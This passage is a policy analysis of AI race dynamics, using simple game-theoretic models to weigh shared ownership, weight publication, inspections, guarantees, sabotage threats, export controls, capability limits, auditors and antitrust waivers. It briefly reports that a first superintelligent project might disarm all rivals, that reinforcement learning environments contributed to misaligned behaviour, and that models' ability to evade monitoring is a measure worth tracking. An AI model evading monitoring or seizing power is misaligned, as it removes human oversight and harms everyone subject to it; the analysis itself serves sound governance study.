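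Bostrom considers the present situation a rough approximation of this model, though he says in an introduction to the paper that he does not have very high confidence in it. More AI companies are moving towards public ownership. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), but has since postponed the sale. Buying shares does not always bring influence, however. Anthropic's founders, for example, plan to keep just over half the votes on most matters.

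Owning shares in a rival's AI companies does little to reassure a government that fears for its security. Bostrom accepts that China might continue its own projects even if it owned a large part of the American companies and trusted the United States to respect its property. The United States could still refuse to sell China the most advanced AI, and faster economic growth could make the United States militarily stronger. He therefore expects shared ownership to reduce the urgency of a rival's program only "at the margins", unless the race became so obviously dangerous that a share of the profits was enough to persuade the rival to step back.

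American officials would have their own objections. They can already block foreign investments in sensitive companies, and an administration that wants to dominate AI is unlikely to invite China to buy a fifth of the leading American developer.

### Sharing between countries

Governments could instead own a project together. Bostrom describes Intelsat, an international consortium that built a global satellite network. Member countries held shares and earned a return, and their votes depended largely on how much they invested in the network and how much they used it. Shared ownership did not prevent a rival project, since the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a competing system, Intersputnik. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* uses Intelsat as its model but proposes giving the joint project a monopoly on AGI, because without one it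 could become another competitor.

A government could share tax revenue, medicines or cheap access to AI services, and may not need to share the technology itself. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a windfall clause could pay out across borders and so reduce hostile competition. Giving a feared rival technology worth $30 billion could harm the giver far more than paying the rival $30 billion, if the rival used the technology to build weapons. The giver would then be more reluctant to promise the technology than the money, and more tempted to break the promise.

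Offering access through a service that the leader can switch off is safer for the leader, but it leaves other countries dependent. China already worries that the United States could control technology China needs, so such an offer might give it another reason to build its own technology.

### Publishing model weights

Publishing a model's weights removes the exclusive gain, much as each public release of genome data reduced what Celera could sell. A government might require developers to publish their weights after a year. In the earlier example, this would reduce the value of an otherwise permanent lead from $1 billion to about $113 million. But open models now catch up in about four months, so the rule would have little effect unless leads became much longer.

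Publication also brings followers closer to the leader, which can make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is 0.4 ahead when enmity is 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.8. If publication halves the lead and enmity stays the same, safety falls to 0.4. Publication makes this race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) similarly warns that openness about code and research could make competition so close that any developer slowed by safety measures would fall behind.

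Publishing a model's weights gives some security to countries that fear being cut off from foreign AI, because no foreign company can switch off a model they run themselves. But a developer that fears a particular rival would also be giving that rival the model, and nobody can take back the copies. Older models with few military uses are therefore the easiest to publish, but publishing them does the least to reduce the value of winning.

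### Why the winner might not pay

A promise to share affects the race only if rivals believe it. If both developers in the simple contest see a 50% chance that the winner will pass on the 30, each spends 17.5, compared with 10 if they trust the promise completely.

The winner would have a huge incentive to escape its promise. In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike pointed out that a company with annual profits of $11 trillion might rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to avoid giving the money away. Even if the clause's drafters had spent $10 million, the company could outspend them by a million to one. Leike doubted that the ratio in any court case had ever been much above a thousand to one. A reader replied that extra spending on lawyers helps less and less. That is probably true in court, but the company could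 also lobby to change the law. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that courts may have no satisfactory remedy even if they find that a developer broke the clause.

Bova and colleagues argue that companies would keep their pledges throughout the race because the pledges make everyone safer. This is a good reason not to withdraw during the race. But once the winner has built its AI safely, it has already had that benefit, and keeping its pledge would only cost it money.

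An outside authority can bind a company that is still subject to the law. OpenAI wanted the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, and they obtained 20 concessions before agreeing. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) announced the outcome after a review of more than a year. Both attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreement. But they also allowed OpenAI to abolish its profit cap, so a promise that depends on regulators lasts only as long as the regulators insist on it.

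No comparable authority stands above a government. Bostrom suggests reassuring foreign shareholders that the United States would not seize an AI company by putting some of the company's data centers abroad, where other countries could seize them if the United States seized the company. The company could also build its data centers to run only while enough countries kept sending a coded signal. The United States would then have to accept that other countries could together shut down its most important AI project.

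Such safeguards might fail against a winner with superintelligence. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers it plausible that the first project to build superintelligence could quickly disarm every other military power, and would then decide alone whether to give any power back. Rivals have more leverage before anyone has won, and they could exchange shares then, while none of them knows which of them will have to share its gains. Each would own part of the winner instead of relying on a promise, although a winner that could ignore the courts could also ignore its shareholders.

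## Policies that reduce fear of a rival

A developer that fears a rival's victory has less reason to hurry if losing would harm it less. In the simple contest, two government laboratories that gain nothing from winning (W = 0) but are harmed by losing (L = −100) each spend 25 and have an expected payoff of −75. If a guarantee cuts the harm of losing from 100 to 20, each spends 5 and has an expected payoff of −15.

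The same guarantee has no effect on two companies with a W of 100 and an L of 0, because losing would not harm them anyway. Each still spends 25 and expects a net gain of 25, so getting them to accept a halt would require paying each at least 25.

| W and L | L after a guarantee removes 80% of the harm | Spending by each, before and after | Expected payoff, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and −100 | −20 | 25, then 5 | −75, then −15 |
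| 50 and −50 | −10 | 25, then 15 | −25, then 5 |
| 100 and 0 | 0 | 25, then 25 | 25, then 25 |

Developers with payoffs of 50 and −50 want a verified mutual halt before the guarantee but refuse one afterwards, because racing is then worth 5 to them. Reassurance can therefore slow a race and also make it harder to stop, as sharing the gains can.

Reassuring one developer also affects its rival. In a contest between unequal stakes, each developer's chance of winning equals its share of the combined stakes. If a laboratory with a stake of 20 faces a company with a stake of 100, the company wins five times in six. The company spends about 14, instead of the 25 it would spend against a rival with an equal stake, because an opponent with less at stake is easier to beat. But it can now expect a net gain of about 69 from the race, so it would want at least that much to call it off.

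### Promises that bind only if rivals join

Some policies leave defeat as harmful as before but make it safer to hold back. In *Gaining Assurances*, Lee illustrates them with the stag hunt, a game with two hunters. A hunter who goes after a hare always gets 3. Two who hunt a stag together get 4 each, but one who hunts it alone gets 0. Hunting the stag is worth the risk only for a hunter who is more than 75% sure the other will join. If someone promised to pay 2 to a hunter left alone, the threshold would fall to 50%, and a payment of 3 would remove the risk. Bank deposit insurance works similarly because savers who know they will get their money back have no reason to join a run.

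AI developers could promise to stop if their rivals sign the same promise. For a developer with payoffs of 50 and −50, the pact is worth 0 if everyone signs. If anyone refuses, the race continues and is still worth −25. Signing can't hurt this developer, but it changes nothing if the rival refuses, so two developers who each expect the other to refuse might never sign.

In Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding*, the economist Alex Tabarrok describes a remedy he designed in 1998, the "dominant assurance contract", which pays a bonus to those who pledged if too few others join. Anyone who expects the effort to fail then has a reason to pledge, so in theory the effort succeeds and nobody pays the bonus. When Tabarrok and two colleagues tested this in the laboratory, about 30% of worthwhile projects succeeded without bonuses and 50% to 60% with them.

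A bonus of 1 would make signing the better choice for the developer with payoffs of 50 and −50, whatever its rival did. It would not ensure that the two companies that race purely for gain both halt. Each would sign to collect the bonus if it expected the other to refuse, but would refuse if it expected the other to sign.

A plain money-back guarantee did not raise contributions in Dawes and colleagues' experiment, partly because people could still leave others to contribute. A pact that takes effect only if every developer signs removes that option at the start, but a developer could still be tempted to continue the work secretly after signing.

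### Checking that rivals have stopped

How reliable inspections must be depends on the developer's motive. A developer with payoffs of 50 and −50 could gain 25 by secretly breaking a halt. If inspectors catch it early, the halt collapses and the race resumes, which is worth −25 to it. It therefore expects to gain from cheating only if the chance of being caught is below 50%. A developer with payoffs of 0 and −100 has no wish to cheat, but it must be more than 50% sure that its rival is complying before it will halt. A developer with payoffs of 100 and 0 would cheat even if it were certain to be caught, because the resumed race is worth 25 to it. Inspections could hold that developer to a halt only if combined with a penalty above 25.

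Inspectors can count chips and measure a data center's electricity use, but neither shows whether a developer is using the chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need access to the developer's records and a way to confirm that the records are complete.

Smaller training runs are harder to find because they need fewer chips. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a run of 10²⁶ calculations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days, while a run a tenth as large would occupy about 2,900. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ would have missed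 most of those models, including some that were the most capable of their time.

Computing power is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI points out that some training techniques add much more ability than others for the same computing power. A developer could stay below a limit on computing power and still pull ahead by finding a better technique.

Rivals could instead test each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* describes a plan for the two companies to do this. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that they dropped the plan after it reached the contract stage. The tests would have given each company direct evidence about the other's safety. They might also have shown each company how close its rival was, and in the formal models such information can make a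 race more dangerous.

An independent inspector could avoid this by reporting only whether each company is keeping to the agreement. The outside evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 come closest to this role, but they work only at companies that have invited them. No comparable inspectors work across the American and Chinese industries. When AI company employees called in July for a way to slow down together, they were still asking governments to help develop the tools.

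### Making defeat less harmful

A government could promise not to use advanced AI against a country that stays out of the race, but this promise is least convincing when it comes from the rival that the country fears. In 1994, as Ukraine was giving up the nuclear weapons on its territory, Russia joined the United States and Britain in promising to respect Ukraine's borders, but it seized Crimea 20 years later. If a laboratory thinks a guarantee has only a 50% chance of holding, its expected harm from losing falls from 100 to 60 rather than 20, and its spending falls to 15 rather than 5.

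A doubtful promise can also raise the risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a preventive attack is especially plausible if a country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. An ally can give a more credible guarantee than an adversary, but only if the ally would still be strong enough to honor it after the adversary won the race.

In a joint project, neither partner loses to the other. Suppose two companies, each with a payoff of 100 for winning and 0 for losing, build the technology together at a total cost of 25 and split the cost and the prize. Each gets 37.5, compared with 25 from racing. Two laboratories with payoffs of 0 for winning and −100 for losing would each get −12.5 on the same terms, compared with −75 from racing. Unusually, both pairs prefer the project to a race, although the laboratories would prefer a halt to either.

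The companies' partnership would still need inspectors, because a company that secretly left and finished alone could get 75. A joint project is also less attractive to a government that wants primacy, because two countries cannot both be dominant.

OpenAI's 2018 charter offered another way to avoid a close finish. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that shared its values and cared about safety if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

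A company's promise to drop out of the race if a rival is close to winning could make the leader more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a close rival takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead. If the runner-up drops out, the leader can take full precautions. Keeping the promise would also be strong evidence against a gain motive, because the company would be giving up an exclusive gain when it was close to getting it.

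But OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival qualified, and the developers it most feared would not have qualified. The charter also gives little guidance if several companies are equally close, as the leading ones now seem to be.

OpenAI's later statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, does not repeat the promise, an omission Euronews (2026) noticed when it compared the two documents. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such collaboration could still slow a race, but a rival can't base its plans on it, because Altman names no trigger and doesn't say that OpenAI would stop competing.

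### Preventing anyone from dominating

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead of promises. It argues that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking its data centers. Knowing this, each state would hold back. The paper calls the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

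If a laboratory had an 80% chance of stopping a rival's project, the expected harm of that project would fall from 100 to 20, as it does with the guarantee. The same threat would deter a company with a W of 100, because racing alone costs 25 and is worthwhile only if the chance of finishing is above 25%, and the threat leaves at most a 20% chance. Sabotage can therefore reassure a fearful developer, as a guarantee does, and also restrain a greedy one, which a guarantee can't do.

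These figures leave out the danger of the threat itself. A state has to discover the rival's project in time and judge its purpose correctly, and a mistake could start a war over harmless research. States that expect sabotage have reason to hide their data centers, which makes mistakes more likely. A greedy state could also use the policy as an excuse to cripple competitors and protect its own lead.

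The Lowy Institute essay argues that deterrence cannot work when the winner takes everything. Nuclear deterrence works because a country under attack can still retaliate, but a country that loses the AI race may never be able to. Each side would then rather launch an unsafe system early than let the other go first. This is a serious objection to threats of retaliation after defeat. It is a weaker objection to sabotage, which happens before anyone has won, provided the project takes long enough for rivals to notice it and act.

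Export controls pursue the same aim more quietly, by making it harder for a rival to get advanced chips. Suppose two governments both have payoffs of 0 and −100, and controls halve what each dollar of one side's spending achieves. The side with free access to chips now wins two times in three:

| | Spending | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, no controls | 25 | 50% | −75 |
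| Side with free access to chips | 22 | 67% | −56 |
| Side under controls | 22 | 33% | −89 |

The controls make one government feel safer and the other less safe, and spending hardly falls. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing down competitors as part of racing, and a country targeted by the controls is likely to see it that way too.

Controls can also make a halt harder to agree on. A developer with a W of 70 and an L of −30 expects −5 from an even race, so it would rather stop. With the advantage shown in the table, it expects about 14 and prefers to keep racing. Controls make the restricted side more eager to stop, but they give the leader less reason to accept a halt.

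A government could use chips to secure an agreement by offering to sell them to any country that let inspectors see how it used them. If the seller opened its own data centers to inspectors too, a buyer that feared a rival would gain both computing power and evidence about what others were doing. A seller that wanted to stay ahead whatever the risk would probably refuse to open its data centers.

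### A shared limit on capability

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits on AI systems themselves, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes their two principles, which are that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one.

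Altman and Brockman want companies to share the same rules so that careful ones don't fall behind. They wrote that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". A company risks losing ground to rivals in this way whether it is motivated by exclusive gains or by fear. They did not propose a level for the first limit, anyone to check compliance or any penalty for breaking the rules. Without these, the proposal does little to reassure a company that fears its rivals or to restrain one that seeks exclusive gains.

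They suggest using perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss. They measure it after pretraining, when a model has learned from a large body of text but has not yet been trained on tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

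Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss alone would make a poor limit, partly because it ignores everything a model learns through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his essay, gives the scores of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's general measure of ability:

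| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Ability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable.

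His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Kaplan also warned that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train.

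Fast progress could also leave inspectors little time to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If the limits were 0.05 apart, a developer would have taken more than two years to get from one to the next at the old pace, but would take less than four months at the new one. The figures also come from a test based on OpenAI's own code, and rivals would need a common test that none of them could train on.

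Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Cheating on several measures is harder than cheating on one, and these are more closely related to the dangers that worry both companies. The measures would also have to cover unreleased models. Anthropic's charts include three such models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last is well ahead of anything the company has released.

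A company racing for gain could accept such limits more readily than a halt, since it could still win. The first company to prove that its safeguards work would be allowed to move on, so companies that want to win would have a reason to do safety research. They would have just as much reason to produce misleading evidence, so someone outside the company has to judge the proof. A company racing from fear needs the same outside judge, because otherwise it would have to take its rival's word that the rival's safeguards work.

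### Auditors and the Manchester Compact

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in which they promised to hire outside auditors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed in December. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

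The accord does not limit how fast a company may go, so it does not change what is at stake in the race. An auditor could reassure a rival only by publishing its findings, and a company that pays its own auditor may prefer one that keeps them private. The accord also covers no Chinese companies. Its main value may come later, if auditors who have learned to examine these companies can check compliance with an agreement that does restrict them.

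Britain has proposed an international agreement on AI that could include both the United States and China. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office in November 2026, Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain intends to use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

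A government that wants to dominate others could sign a pledge to keep AI under human control without giving anything up, since it would want its own AI to be obedient. Its rivals could not tell from the pledge who would control the AI. Disclosure and independent checks could reassure them more, if the checks included government projects and covered training as well as finished products.

### Competition law

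If two companies fear each other, a pact between them to delay better products may still violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, even if its purpose is safety.

Amodei's September essay asked the U.S. government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, according to Yildirim's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026). Stan reports that consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google later that month. A court could take years to decide when safety cooperation becomes a cartel, and the companies have to plan in the meantime.

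Pachocki's idea may carry less legal risk, because each company could adopt the limits individually. Antitrust law generally allows rivals to behave alike if they have not agreed to do so. But a company that fears its rivals wants assurance that they will follow, and exchanging assurances begins to look like an agreement. Sharing technical data to verify the limits could raise similar suspicions.

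A narrow antitrust waiver could allow companies to agree on safety thresholds and share evidence through an independent auditor, while forbidding any discussion of prices or customers. It could also require them to publish the terms and admit smaller competitors. A company that only wanted to reduce the danger would have little reason to object to these conditions, but one that hoped to protect its market might. Congress could also set the limits by law. Companies would then not need an agreement, and a company that wanted to race for the gains could not avoid the limits by refusing to sign one.
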